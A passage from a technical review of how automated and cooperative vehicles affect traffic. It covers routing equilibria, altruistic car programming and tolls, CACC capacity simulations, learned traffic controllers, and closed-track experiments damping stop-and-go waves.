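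Merging can be easier to solve. Suppose a car on the highway and a car on the ramp reach the merge together. If one gives way, it loses 2 seconds and the other loses nothing. If both press on, they brake hard and lose 6 seconds each, and if both hesitate, they lose 3 each. Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other, but neither knows what the other will do. A radio message that settles who goes first is enough, because neither car then gains by breaking the agreement. A rule that cars take turns does the same for human drivers. In the gap-keeping example with ten cut-ins, a message is not enough, because a car still gains by closing its gap after everyone has agreed to keep it. That case needs a payment, an enforced rule or a common owner.

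### Self-interested automated cars

Coordination is more valuable when automated cars take up less road space than human-driven ones, because a planner can put each type of car where it slows traffic least. Lazar and colleagues give an example, worked here for automated cars that take up a quarter of the space of human-driven ones, the largest difference they consider realistic. Each hour, 500 human-driven and 1,000 automated cars travel between two towns by one of two routes. One route always takes an hour. The other is a highway that takes (4x + y)/3 hours, where x and y are the thousands of human-driven and automated cars using it each hour.

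When human drivers and automated cars each choose their own route, they all take the highway and need an hour. If the human drivers took the other road, their trips would still last an hour, but the automated cars would need only 20 minutes, and the average would fall to 33 minutes. Self-interested routing makes the average trip 1.8 times as long as the optimum, well above the 4/3 limit that applies when all cars are of one type. Lazar and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit when the two types of car can differ without restriction.

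They do find limits for a given difference in road space. If delays are linear and one type of car takes up k times as much road as the other, with k below about 3, the ratio is at most 4/(4 − k), which reduces to 4/3 when k is 1. The time gaps of 1.4 and 0.7 seconds in the previous section give a k of 1.75 at 30 m/s, so the limit is about 1.8. For delays that rise with the fourth power of flow, their limit for the same cars is nearly 16, but they don't show that any network comes close to it.

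A bad traffic pattern sometimes persists only because nobody organizes the switch to a better one. Lazar and colleagues note that automated cars might keep shorter gaps than human drivers on highways but longer ones on neighborhood streets, to protect pedestrians. In their example, each type of car is on the wrong road, but no driver gains by switching alone. If everyone switched roads at once, all trips would take half as long, and again no driver would gain by switching alone.

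Adding automated cars can raise total delay because of Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. Roughgarden and Tardos describe two routes, each made up of a road that always takes an hour and a road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly between the routes, and the trip takes 1.5 hours. If an instant link is added that lets drivers use both variable roads and skip both fixed ones, everyone takes it and the trip takes 2 hours.

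*How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) shows that automation can have the same effect as the new link. In its example network, automated cars double the capacity of the middle road but not of the roads leading to and from it. When one car in ten becomes automated, total delay rises about 3%, from 504.3 to 518.6. In a variant where every road gains some capacity, total delay is higher with full automation than with no automation.

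These networks are constructed to produce the paradox, so they show that it is possible rather than likely. Mehr and Horowitz also prove that total delay cannot rise if all trips share one origin and one destination and automation raises capacity by the same proportion on every road. Each automated car then counts as a fixed fraction of a human-driven one, so replacing human-driven cars with automated ones is like reducing demand. This guarantee fails when there are several origins and destinations. In one example, automating only the trips between two points saves time on those trips but adds more delay to others. If delay increases linearly with traffic and the capacity gain is the same on every road, total delay rises by at most a third.

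### Automated cars that put others first

An owner or a planner could instead program automated cars to choose whatever minimizes everyone's total travel time. Yi and Wei call such cars altruistic and prove that they never raise total travel time where drivers choose only among parallel roads, or among several sets of parallel roads one after another. But altruistic cars can raise it in more complex networks. In one six-road example, total travel time rises as the share of altruistic cars grows to about 5%, because these cars take a slow direct road to relieve the others, and self-interested drivers then change routes in a way that wastes much of the benefit.

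Self-interested drivers can also completely cancel the benefit of altruistic cars. If the fixed road in Pigou's example takes 48 minutes instead of an hour, then in the user equilibrium 80% of drivers take the variable road, 20% take the fixed one, and every trip takes 48 minutes. If some cars altruistically take the fixed road, self-interested drivers can replace them on the variable road, so that every trip still takes 48 minutes.

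| Altruistic share | Average trip (minutes) | Self-interested drivers | Altruistic cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | 48 | – |
| 20% | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 40% | 41 | 36 | 48 |
| 60% | 38 | 24 | 48 |

Until altruistic cars make up 20% of traffic, they only replace self-interested drivers who would have used the fixed road. Those drivers move to the variable road and fill the space the altruistic cars left. Beyond 20%, no self-interested drivers are left on the fixed road, so each additional altruistic car reduces congestion on the variable road. Average travel time is lowest when 60% of cars are altruistic.

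Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, find the same pattern at a weaving ramp, where an on-ramp lies just before an off-ramp, so entering and exiting cars cross paths. Through traffic in the outer lane can stay there or move to the inner lane to avoid the crossing cars. In their examples, too many human drivers move to the inner lane because they ignore the disruption they cause there. A central controller decides how many of the automated cars stay in the outer lane, and human drivers then take whichever option is quicker for them.

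Total delay in their main example doesn't change until about 60% of the through vehicles in the outer lane are automated. It then falls to its minimum at about 70%. The 60% threshold equals the share of drivers who would have stayed in the outer lane without any automation. Below it, for every automated car that stays, a human driver moves over. While total delay is falling, the automated cars' own delay rises significantly and the human drivers benefit. In another example, the fall begins at about 65% if all the drivers behave alike and at about 75% if drivers and automated cars vary in how much weight they give to other vehicles' delay. Cars that give some weight to their own delay never bring the total down to the optimum.

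Wang and colleagues fitted their cost formulas to 415 runs of the traffic simulator SUMO. In separate runs, the formulas predicted the share of cars staying in the outer lane with an average error of 1% to 2%, which rose to as much as 11% when the speed limits changed. The formulas suit light traffic without queues, so they do not cover the breakdowns that cause most delay at such places. In the model, automated cars also follow no more closely and react no faster than human-driven cars, so any gain comes from coordination alone.

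### Tolls and who decides

Tolls can achieve the same coordination with human drivers. A toll equal to the value of the delay each driver imposes on others, x·t′(x), makes the self-interested choice the optimal one. In the 48-minute example, this toll on the variable road is worth 24 minutes of a driver's time. At that price, 40% of drivers use that road and the average trip falls to 38 minutes. In Vickrey's model, a toll that rises from zero at 8:12 to the value of 24 minutes at 9:00, then falls back to zero at 9:12, removes the queue.

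In both cases, drivers are no better off until the authority gives the money back. A driver on the variable road spends 24 minutes travelling and pays a toll worth another 24 minutes. If the authority shares the revenue equally, each driver receives the value of 9.6 minutes and everyone is better off. In reality, people value their time differently, so the quicker road would be used mostly by those who can afford the toll.

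Mixed traffic complicates the pricing. In the example with 500 human-driven and 1,000 automated cars, a human-driven car on the highway causes four times as much delay as an automated one. The correct tolls are worth 80 minutes for a human-driven car and 20 minutes for an automated one, which send each type to the right road. A single toll would give both types the same choice, so it could not reliably separate them. Yi and Wei point out that tolls are no longer guaranteed to reach the optimum if only some of the traffic responds to them. They cite Brown and Marden's earlier proof that any pricing rule that ignores the layout of the network and improves some networks must make others worse.

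The outcome also depends on who programs the cars. A private owner would normally want the quickest trip, and a manufacturer that sells to private owners has little reason to offer anything else. A large fleet operator has more reason to send some cars by a slower route, because its cars delay one another. Suppose one operator runs half the cars in the 48-minute example and cares only about its own passengers' total travel time. Its best choice is to send 30% of its cars down the variable road and the rest down the fixed one. This self-interested choice cuts the average trip from 48 minutes to 42, well over half of the possible gain. But the operator's own passengers average 45 minutes while everyone else takes 39, so customers would have a reason to leave.

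A road authority could set the objective by law or make it a condition of using a reserved lane. It would then need to stop owners from switching it off, because drivers' conflicting interests would carry over into how they want their cars programmed. At the 60% share in the table above, altruistic cars take no longer than they did before, but their owners see other people make the same trip in half the time. Any one of these owners could save 24 minutes by changing a setting.

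If every car took part, owners could take turns on the slow road. Each would take it on three trips out of five and average 38 minutes instead of 48, so everyone would gain over time. If only some cars took part, they would always be on the slow road and could not take turns. Their owners would then need compensation, most naturally from the drivers on the faster road. All these calculations assume a fixed number of trips, although quicker trips may attract new traffic.

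## Computer simulations of cooperative driving

The equations for capacity and stability describe a single lane that no vehicles enter or leave. A microsimulation can add ramps, lane changes and impatient drivers, because it moves each vehicle separately, using rules for car following and lane changing. It is also the only practical way to study a highway where most cars have CACC, since no such highway exists. But it requires many assumptions about how people drive, and some of them affect the result more than the technology does.

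### How researchers build and calibrate the models

A microsimulation advances in short steps, often a tenth of a second. At each step, the program calculates every vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the vehicles around it, then moves the vehicle forward. The researcher sets the road layout, the number of vehicles entering per hour and the share of each type. Entry times and preferred speeds are partly random, so each case needs several runs.

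Liu and colleagues ran their CACC study on two programs written independently by California PATH, a transport research programme at Berkeley, and by Delft University of Technology. In the Delft program, each driver has a score for how much they want to change lanes, based on their route, the speed they could gain and any preferred lane. A driver with a low score stays in lane, and one with a higher score changes lanes if there is a free gap. At a still higher score, the driver also matches speed with the next lane, and at the highest scores a driver in that lane slows down to make room.

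A CACC car joins a string when the car ahead has a radio, is less than 2 seconds away and is not the tenth in its string. The driver switches the system off to merge, exit or let another car in.

Both teams calibrated their human drivers on 13 miles of State Route 99 near Sacramento, using detector counts from 4 a.m. to noon on 6 October 2015. They compared the simulated hourly flow M with the counted flow C by a standard traffic-engineering measure:

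GEH = √[2(M − C)² / (M + C)]

A GEH value below 5 counts as a good match. At 6,000 vehicles per hour, that allows an error of about 390 vehicles per hour, or 6.5%. The teams required a good match in at least 85% of five-minute intervals and an average error below 10%. The PATH program had a good match in 94% of intervals and an average error of 8.2%, and the Delft program had a good match in 95% and an average error of 9.1%.

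This is a respectable fit for a road with several interacting bottlenecks, but the PATH team had to vary drivers' reaction times by location. They used 0.8 seconds on most of the road, 1.0 seconds where visibility was poor, and 0.4 seconds before a busy exit where people change lanes at the last moment. Simulated flows near that exit were still off by about 14%. Drivers might also behave differently once most of the cars around them are automated.

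Calibration on 2015 traffic could not test the simulated CACC cars. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles on Highways* (Xiao, 2020), a Delft doctoral thesis that develops one of the two programs, reports that the rule for how these cars follow the vehicle ahead comes from a road test of four vehicles. Liu and colleagues note that the test data cover only mild disturbances in free-flowing traffic.

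### A single lane

An earlier PATH study, *Development and Evaluation of Selected Mobility Applications for VII* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2011; journal version 2012), excluded lane changing by simulating a straight, one-lane road 6.5 km long with a speed limit of 120 km/h. The automated cars used time gaps that 16 members of the public had chosen in a road test, which averaged about 1.5 seconds for ACC and 0.7 seconds for CACC.

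ACC made almost no difference to capacity, which stayed between 2,031 and 2,101 vehicles per hour whatever the share of ACC cars, against a nominal 2,200 for human drivers. This is largely because the ACC cars were set to the same 1.5-second time gap that the human drivers kept on average. The human drivers' average headway was 1.64 seconds, which includes the car's own length.

With CACC on every vehicle, capacity rose to about 4,000 vehicles per hour. ACC and CACC followed the same basic control rule in this model, so the gain came from the shorter gap that the model assumed radio would allow. Most of the gain came at high CACC shares, as the squared rule for randomly mixed traffic predicts. With ACC on 10% of the cars and CACC on 20%, 50% or 80%, and humans driving the rest, capacity was 2,090, 2,389 or 2,963 vehicles per hour, respectively. It was 3,389 with 90% CACC and 10% ACC, so converting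 the last tenth of the traffic to CACC added about 600 more.

### Several lanes, merges and exits

Liu and colleagues simulated the same technology on a four-lane road. The table combines the capacities they found for an open stretch with Xiao's results for the same kind of road at a ramp entrance. All figures are in vehicles per hour per lane.

| Share with CACC | Open road, PATH | Open road, Delft | At a merge, Delft | Leaving a queue at the merge, Delft |
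|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,120 | 2,124 | 2,031 | 1,684 |
| 20% | 2,209 | 2,222 | 2,094 | 1,774 |
| 40% | 2,415 | 2,353 | 2,197 | 1,837 |
| 60% | 2,723 | 2,620 | 2,400 | 1,999 |
| 80% | 3,106 | 3,092 | 2,708 | 2,268 |
| 100% | 3,465 | 3,824 | 3,293 | 2,725 |

The two programs agree closely up to 80%, and both show the expected quadratic rise. The study's abstract gives a maximum of 3,080 vehicles per hour, which doesn't match the study's capacity table. That number is close to the 3,084 and 3,078 that the PATH program produced beside an on-ramp and an off-ramp, so it may be a capacity near ramps rather than on open road.

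The PATH maximum is lower than the 4,000 of the single-lane study, and much of the difference comes from limiting strings to ten cars, with 1.5 seconds between strings. At the speed and vehicle length of the 2011 study, this limit alone would cut theoretical capacity by about 9%. Flow also falls because lane changes disturb traffic, some string leaders prefer to drive slowly and hold up everyone behind them, and many strings never reach ten cars. Liu and colleagues put the theoretical capacity with the string limit at 3,721, and their simulated road achieved 93% of it.

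The gap between 3,465 and 3,824 vehicles per hour is due more to programming. PATH cars were 5 metres long and Delft cars 4 metres, which accounts for over a third of the difference in average headway. The PATH program also had stricter conditions for releasing cars onto the road, and its drivers changed lanes more aggressively. Calibration had hidden these differences in human traffic by bringing the two programs' results to within four vehicles per hour of each other.

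Merging traffic reduces the gain from CACC. In the PATH simulations, the main road was already at capacity when the ramp traffic arrived. When all vehicles used CACC, throughput fell by 13% with 1,200 vehicles per hour joining and by 15% with 1,500. Human-driven traffic lost only 2% at the higher ramp flow. CACC's advantage over human driving therefore shrank from 63% without merging traffic to 41% at the busiest merge.

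At low penetration, CACC could increase delay at a merge. The Delft team kept the main-road demand at 2,000 vehicles per hour per lane, close to human capacity, and varied the traffic on the ramp. With 400 vehicles joining per hour, putting CACC on 20% of cars reduced average delay by 39%. With 1,200 joining, it increased delay by 9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that drivers kept switching the system off to make room for others and so returned to longer gaps. At 80% penetration, the delay at this busier merge was 88% lower than with human drivers.

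Xiao measured how often vehicles equipped with CACC used it. When 20% of vehicles had CACC, only 3.5% of the traffic at the merge was using it. Another 14.3% had fallen back to ACC because the car ahead had no radio, and drivers had taken over in the remaining 2.2%. Even when every car had CACC, drivers were controlling 18% of them manually just before traffic at the merge broke down and 42% afterwards.

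This helps explain why the capacity drop persisted. In Xiao's simulations, the flow leaving a queue was 15% to 17% below the merge's capacity at every penetration rate, and the drop did not shrink as penetration rose. In congestion, collision warnings and the need to yield lead more drivers to take over. When they switch the system back on, each car takes time to close the gap that has opened. Full CACC raises the flow out of a queue by 62%, but preventing the queue still increases flow by the same proportion as it does with human drivers.

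Exits were even harder to handle. When a quarter of the traffic wanted to leave and every car had CACC, throughput fell to 1,864 vehicles per hour per lane, below the 1,962 for human drivers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CACC, because its total flow was much larger, so about 3,500 cars per hour were heading for one ramp, compared with 2,100 for human drivers. But the dense strings of cars also left few gaps for changing lanes. Telling drivers to start changing lanes 3 km before the exit instead of 1.5 km raised the share of traffic that could leave without a breakdown in flow from 5–10% to 15–20%.

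Liu and colleagues also simulated the whole SR-99 corridor with its real demand. Total travel time was 8,773 vehicle-hours with human drivers, 8,754 with CACC on 20% of vehicles (0.2% less) and 6,683 with CACC on all of them. Most of the congestion disappeared as the share of vehicles with CACC rose from 20% to 60%, and extra capacity could save little time after that. This is why a 63% gain in capacity cut travel time by only 24%.

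### Three answers for ACC

ACC performed worse in the multi-lane study than in the single-lane one. Open-road capacity fell from 2,120 to 1,962 vehicles per hour per lane as the share of ACC cars rose to 100%, and with just 300 vehicles per hour joining from a ramp, it fell to 1,834. The cars in this model amplify disturbances because they don't meet the string stability condition, k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2. With the gains Xiao gives, k₁ = 0.23 and k₂ = 0.07, and a gap of 1.1 seconds, the left side is 0.43.

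Heaslip, Goodall and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Assessment of Capacity Changes Due to Automated Vehicles on Interstate Corridors*, a study for Virginia's road authority. On a basic freeway segment, capacity rose by 28% with ACC on every vehicle and by 92% with CACC. They took their vehicle rules from the research literature and gave ACC cars short headways. On a model of Interstate 95, those headways sometimes made traffic worse. In congestion, frequent stop-and-go driving made ACC traffic slower than human traffic, and adding communication reduced the problem.

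ACC can lower capacity, leave it unchanged or raise it by more than a quarter, depending on the gap and controller the modeller chooses. The PATH versions seem more realistic, because one used gaps that people had chosen and the other used a response measured on real cars. In all three studies, CACC does much better than ACC when every vehicle is equipped.

### Reserved lanes, radios and lane-change limits

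If CACC gains little at first because equipped cars seldom follow one another, a road authority can try to group them together or give them more cars to follow. It can do the second with awareness radios, which broadcast a human-driven car's position and speed so that a CACC car can follow it at a short gap. Because the human driver does nothing differently, this is an unusually clean test of the effect of communication alone.

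In the single-lane study, Shladover and colleagues found that radios on all the human-driven cars raised capacity by 7% when 20% of vehicles had CACC. On the four-lane road, the gain was 4% at the same CACC share, and it almost disappeared at 80% CACC because few human-driven cars remained.

Radios helped more at a busy merge. The table gives the PATH results when 40% of vehicles had CACC and 1,500 vehicles per hour joined the highway.

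| Measure | Vehicles per hour per lane | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,152 | – |
| Reserved lane, entry at fixed points only | 2,248 | 4% |
| Reserved lane, entry anywhere | 2,306 | 7% |
| Radios on all human-driven cars | 2,340 | 9% |
| Reserved lane with open entry, plus radios | 2,443 | 14% |

The reserved lane draws CACC cars to the left and leaves room for merging traffic on the right. Fixed entry points weakened this effect in this test because the entry lay beyond the merge, so CACC cars couldn't move over in time to make room. On open road, the evidence for a reserved lane is unclear. Liu and colleagues describe substantial gains at 40% and 60% penetration, but the values they print with their graph show no gain at 40% and a 4% loss at 60%.

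A reserved lane can also make traffic much worse if it opens before enough cars can use it. In *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane Into a Dedicated CACC Lane*, Xiao, Wang and van Arem (2020) simulated reserving the SR-99 carpool lane for CACC cars instead. Total travel time rose by 42% when 10% of vehicles had CACC and by 31% when 20% had it. At 30% there was almost no change, and at 40% and 50% travel time fell by 31% and 36%. The break-even point was near 30% because about 29% of vehicles could use the original carpool lane during the morning peak, so a smaller share of CACC cars left the lane underused and crowded everyone else into the other lanes.

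Owners of CACC cars still did better than other drivers at the low penetration rates, so they might welcome a lane that slowed traffic as a whole. The lane also created a hazard, because its traffic in some places moved up to 100 km/h faster than traffic in the lane beside it, and cars could cross between the two anywhere.

Some of the savings at 40% and 50% penetration come from the CACC cars themselves rather than the reserved lane. Xiao and colleagues compared a road with a carpool lane and no CACC cars to one with a CACC lane and many CACC cars, so their result combines both effects. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of the same road, 40% penetration greatly relieved congestion without a reserved lane.

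Another measure asks drivers in a string not to change lanes merely to go faster. It raised open-road capacity by 3.5% at full penetration but did little at 60% or below, where human drivers went on changing lanes as before. On a small scale, self-interest conflicts with coordination here, because each driver gives up a chance to go faster so that the strings stay together. The simulation assumes that drivers agree to this and doesn't test whether they would.

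In all of these PATH and Delft simulations, drivers merge manually and cars can't coordinate merges by radio. Such coordination might recover some of the losses at ramps, but Wang, He and Li's weaving-ramp simulations suggest that this could also require a large share of equipped cars.

### Controllers that learn by trial and error

The CACC cars above follow rules that engineers wrote. In reinforcement learning, the controller instead learns how to drive by trying out actions in the simulator, receiving a numerical reward for the result, and adjusting its behavior to earn more. The researcher chooses only what the controller can observe and what earns a reward. The reward can be the speed or throughput of all the traffic, so the automated car is trained to improve the overall flow even though the people around it drive in their own interest.

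*Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to several small road layouts with few automated cars. In the simplest, 22 cars drive around a single-lane ring and one of them is automated. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Its reward rises with the average speed of all the cars and falls when it accelerates or brakes hard. The learned controller eliminated the stop-and-go waves. Across the layouts, automating 4% to 7% of the cars raised average speed by up to 57% over human driving.

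On a ring road, the number of cars is fixed, so flow rises by the same percentage as average speed. But the gain is measured against traffic already full of waves, and nobody can cut in front of the automated car or join from a ramp. A real road with a bottleneck downstream would gain less.

Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues (2018), in *Lagrangian Control through Deep-RL*, simulated a bottleneck. Their road resembles a smaller version of the approach to the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, narrowing from four lanes to two and then to one. The controller receives summary data on traffic along the road and sets target speeds for the automated cars in each section. It is rewarded for the flow out of the bottleneck. With 10% of cars automated and demand high, it raised outflow by 200 vehicles per hour, or 25%. In effect, the automated cars hold traffic back so that fewer vehicles reach the narrowing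 at once.

A 25% gain of 200 vehicles per hour implies a baseline of about 800 vehicles per hour through the final lane. That is less than half of what a real freeway lane carries, so the simulated human drivers left a lot of room for improvement. The controller performed about as well as ramp metering, which uses traffic signals to limit how many vehicles enter a road, so human drivers who obey a signal could have provided much the same benefit.

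The central controller needs data from the whole road. In a 2020 follow-up, Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues controlled each automated car separately at the same bottleneck. Throughput rose by 20% when 5% of cars were automated and by 33% when 40% were. The method also produced effective strategies for cars that used only what they could sense nearby, which makes it easier to deploy. Members of the group later ran a learned controller on Interstate 24.

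A learned controller is especially vulnerable to errors in the simulator. It is trained on one model of human driving, perhaps over millions of runs, and may come to depend on behaviour that real drivers don't show. For example, if simulated drivers rarely move into large gaps, training will not discourage the controller from leaving them.

### Which assumptions matter most

The choice of time gap has the largest effect on the CACC results. Earlier PATH simulations used a gap of 0.5 seconds and gave 4,550 vehicles per hour when every vehicle had CACC, according to Xiao. With the gaps that 16 volunteers chose, the figure fell to 3,970. It would fall further if the public were more cautious than the volunteers.

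The capacity gain also depends on how much drivers use the system, and Xiao assumes they keep CACC on whenever conditions allow. If one driver in five had it off at any given moment, a road where every car was equipped would perform much like the 80% row of the capacity table, and the PATH gain would fall from 63% to 47%. Lost radio messages would have a similar effect, but Xiao also assumes that the data are accurate and arrive without delay or loss.

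The human baseline is reasonable but somewhat low. The simulated human drivers in the PATH and Delft work achieve about 2,120 vehicles per hour per lane, while the Highway Capacity Manual gives 2,250 to 2,400. Against the top of that range, the PATH maximum would be a 44% gain instead of 63%. The simulations also add no signals or speed limits to help the human drivers, so they compare coordinated automated vehicles with largely uncoordinated people.

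When few vehicles have CACC, the predicted gains are smaller than the models' errors. Both programs predict 4% to 5% more capacity with CACC on 20% of vehicles, but their simulated flows on SR-99 were off by 8% to 9% on average. Comparing two runs of the same program cancels some of that error, and the agreement between the two teams adds some confidence. But both teams used the same CACC following rule, string limit and calibration data, so their results could be wrong for the same reason.

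These models provide little evidence about safety. In both programs, a simulated driver takes over whenever a collision is likely, and Liu and colleagues state that this guarantees runs without collisions. The capacity figures therefore don't account for delays from crashes that automation might cause or prevent. The corridor simulations also keep demand fixed. In the carpool-lane study, for instance, everyone who loses access to the faster lane keeps carpooling, although if even a few stopped, they would add vehicles to a road that is already full.

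## Closed-track experiments on damping waves

Simulations rely on assumptions about how people drive. On a closed track, researchers can use real drivers and still control the number of cars, the shape of the road and when one car starts to behave differently. The best-known closed-track experiments tested whether a single car can damp a stop-and-go wave.

### Jams without a bottleneck

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan published the first experimental evidence that a jam can form with no bottleneck or lane change. They put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres around and asked the drivers to hold 30 km/h. The cars began evenly spaced and at the same speed, but small differences grew until a cluster of slow cars formed and travelled backwards around the ring, about as fast as jams do on a highway. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama,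 Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the jam took roughly ten minutes to form.

A news report on the experiment, *An accident?* (2008), attributed such jams simply to too many cars on the road. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, the same research group (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) varied the number of identical small cars from 10 to 40 on a 314-metre ring in a baseball stadium. On the second day, traffic ran smoothly with 25 cars, jammed with 32 or more, and could do either with 28 to 30.

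On the first day, however, speeds did not become more variable as cars were added to the ring, even when it held 40. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extremely cautious drivers who did not try to reach the target speed. Traffic stability therefore seems to have depended on how people drove as well as on the number of cars.

### One controlled car on a ring

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated Sugiyama's experiment in Arizona with a car that could control its own speed. They used 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circle 260 metres around, slightly larger than the original because American cars are longer. University employees without special training drove the other cars. A trained driver always steered the controlled car, even when a computer set its speed.

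Stern and colleagues told drivers to imagine rush-hour traffic, not to tailgate or overtake, and to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" if a gap opened. They wanted to keep the human drivers from smoothing out the waves themselves. The instructions also made waves more likely. Waves appeared within one to three minutes, much sooner than in Japan, although the cars and spacing differed too.

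Each test lasted 7 to 10 minutes. All the drivers followed the same instructions until a wave had lasted at least 45 seconds, and then the controlled car changed its behavior. A camera in the middle of the ring tracked every car, and scanners plugged into the cars recorded their fuel use.

### How the controlled car chose its speed

A car caught in waves alternates between driving faster and slower than its average speed. If it held that average speed, it would cover the same distance in the same time without the braking. The gap to the car ahead would widen as that car pulled away after each wave, then shrink as it slowed for the next one.

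Experiment A applied this idea with a rule called FollowerStopper. A person outside the car supplies a target speed, and the car drives at that speed until safety requires something slower. Three boundaries determine when it slows down:

boundary distance = c + (closing speed)² / 2d

The closing speed is how much faster the car is moving than the one ahead, or zero if the car ahead is pulling away. The second term is the distance the car needs to lose its closing speed at a deceleration of d.

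| Commanded speed at the boundary | c | d | Distance when closing at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | 6.0 m | 0.5 m/s² | 15 m |
| Speed of the car ahead | 5.25 m | 1.0 m/s² | 9.75 m |
| Zero | 4.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | 7.5 m |

Suppose the target is 7.5 m/s and the car ahead is moving at 4.5 m/s. The controlled car holds 7.5 m/s until the gap shrinks to 15 metres. Its commanded speed then falls steadily to 4.5 m/s at 9.75 metres and reaches zero at 7.5 metres. In practice, the closing speed falls as the car brakes, so these boundaries move closer to the car ahead. Once both cars travel at 7.5 m/s, a gap of 6 metres, or 0.8 seconds, is enough to hold that speed, so the rule needs a large gap only while absorbing a wave.

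Experiment C used a proportional-integral controller, a common industrial type that responds to the present error and to the build-up of past errors. The error here is the car's departure from the average speed of traffic. Nobody supplies a target, because the car works out its own many times a second:

1. It averages its own speed over the last 38 seconds, which is about one lap.
2. It adds a catch-up allowance, which rises from zero at a gap of 7 metres to 1 m/s at 30 metres.
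3. It blends this target with the speed of the car ahead. Within a safety distance of at least 4 metres, only the speed of the car ahead counts. From 2 metres beyond that distance, only the target counts.
4. It combines the result with its previous command. At long gaps it moves halfway from the old command to the new value, and at short gaps it adopts the new value at once.

If the average speed is 6 m/s and the gap is 18.5 metres, the target speed is 6.5 m/s. If the previous command was 6 m/s, the next is 6.25 m/s. The "saturation" in the controller's full name refers to the limits at short and long gaps, which keep the car from hitting the one ahead or falling far behind it.

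In Experiment B, a trained human driver smoothed the traffic without automatic speed control. An observer calculated the car's average speed over the previous lap and radioed it to the driver, who held that speed unless safety required a slower one.

### What happened to the traffic

The table compares the first interval with a wave to the best interval under control, averaged over all the cars on the ring.

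| Measure | A: FollowerStopper | B: trained driver | C: proportional-integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Speed variation (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 (−81%) | 2.36 → 1.19 (−50%) | 3.85 → 1.74 (−55%) |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 (−99%) | 9.50 → 2.27 (−76%) | 9.66 → 2.47 (−74%) |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 (−43%) | 21.8 → 17.0 (−22%) | 29.0 → 20.9 (−28%) |
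| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 (+14%) | 1,828 → 2,008 (+10%) | 1,755 → 1,711 (−2.5%) |

Stern and colleagues report that fuel use fell by up to 40% and throughput rose by up to 15%. Both figures come from Experiment A, where the results depended heavily on the controlled car's target speed. At 6.5 m/s, the car weakened the wave without removing it. At 7.5 m/s, traffic was almost steady. At 8 m/s, the target was faster than the surrounding traffic, so the car had to brake, which brought the wave back.

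Experiment B shows that smoothing traffic does not require automation. One driver following a simple rule halved the speed variation and cut fuel use by more than a fifth, and the wave returned when the driver went back to closing gaps. But this driver was a member of the research team who had practised extensively and relied on an observer for the right speed. Ordinary drivers would need the same information and a reason to act on it.

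Experiment C reversed this arrangement by automating the speed without outside information. It greatly reduced braking and fuel use but did not raise throughput. The controller removed the first wave, then damped another that formed. This suggests that knowing the right speed for the whole ring helps raise flow, though three tests with waves of different strengths are not enough to separate that effect from chance.

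The evidence for smoother driving is much stronger than the evidence for higher throughput. In Experiment A, the highest flow, 2,133 vehicles per hour, came after the researchers had switched the controller off. Traffic was still fairly smooth on average during that interval, so it may have benefited from the earlier control, but the figure shows how much flow could change for other reasons. A second period at 7.5 m/s, just after the wave had returned, gave 1,938 vehicles per hour, only 6% more than during the original wave. In Experiment B, the gain falls from 10% to 5% if flow is compared with the wave that came after the control period.

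All these intervals were short. In Experiment A, the waves had lasted only 47 seconds, little more than one lap, when the controller took over, and the best control interval lasted 55 seconds. Choosing the best interval afterwards also favors the controller. Fuel use and braking, by contrast, fell in every control interval of all three experiments.

### Why the emission estimates are lower

*Quantifying air quality benefits resulting from few autonomous vehicles stabilizing traffic* (Stern, Chen and colleagues, 2019) later estimated emissions from the same tests. Its headline result is a 15% reduction in carbon dioxide. This seems to conflict with a 40% fuel saving, because a petrol car's carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, but much of the conflict disappears when the experiments are considered separately.

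| Experiment | Fuel, measured | Carbon dioxide, modelled |
|---|---|---|
| A | −43% | −31% |
| B | −22% | −27% |
| C | −28% | −15% |

The 40% is the best result from Experiment A, and the 15% is from Experiment C. Later papers sometimes mix up these results. For example, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists 15% for FollowerStopper, which achieved 31%.

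The remaining differences come from the method. The 2019 estimates use MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's emissions model, which calculates the power each car needed every second from its speed and acceleration, then applies typical emission rates for that power. The scanners recorded the fuel each engine burned. At about 2.35 kg of carbon dioxide per litre of petrol, the model's figures correspond to about 33 litres per 100 km during the waves in all three experiments. The scanners recorded between 22 and 29.

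For Experiment A, both methods give a saving of about 10 litres per 100 km, and the model's percentage is lower only because its baseline fuel use is higher. For the other two experiments, the methods also give different amounts saved. The scanner readings are better evidence of how much fuel these particular cars used.

Estimates for other pollutants depend even more on the model. The estimated cut in nitrogen oxides is 61% to 74% with MOVES. Briani, Manzo and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of NOx and O3 reduction by dissipating traffic waves*, applied a different model to the same tests and found cuts of 12% to 24%. Their figures are per second rather than per mile, but using traffic speed to convert them raises the range only to about 20% to 27%. Briani and colleagues attribute the difference from the MOVES estimates to the models.

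### Cooperation among miniature cars

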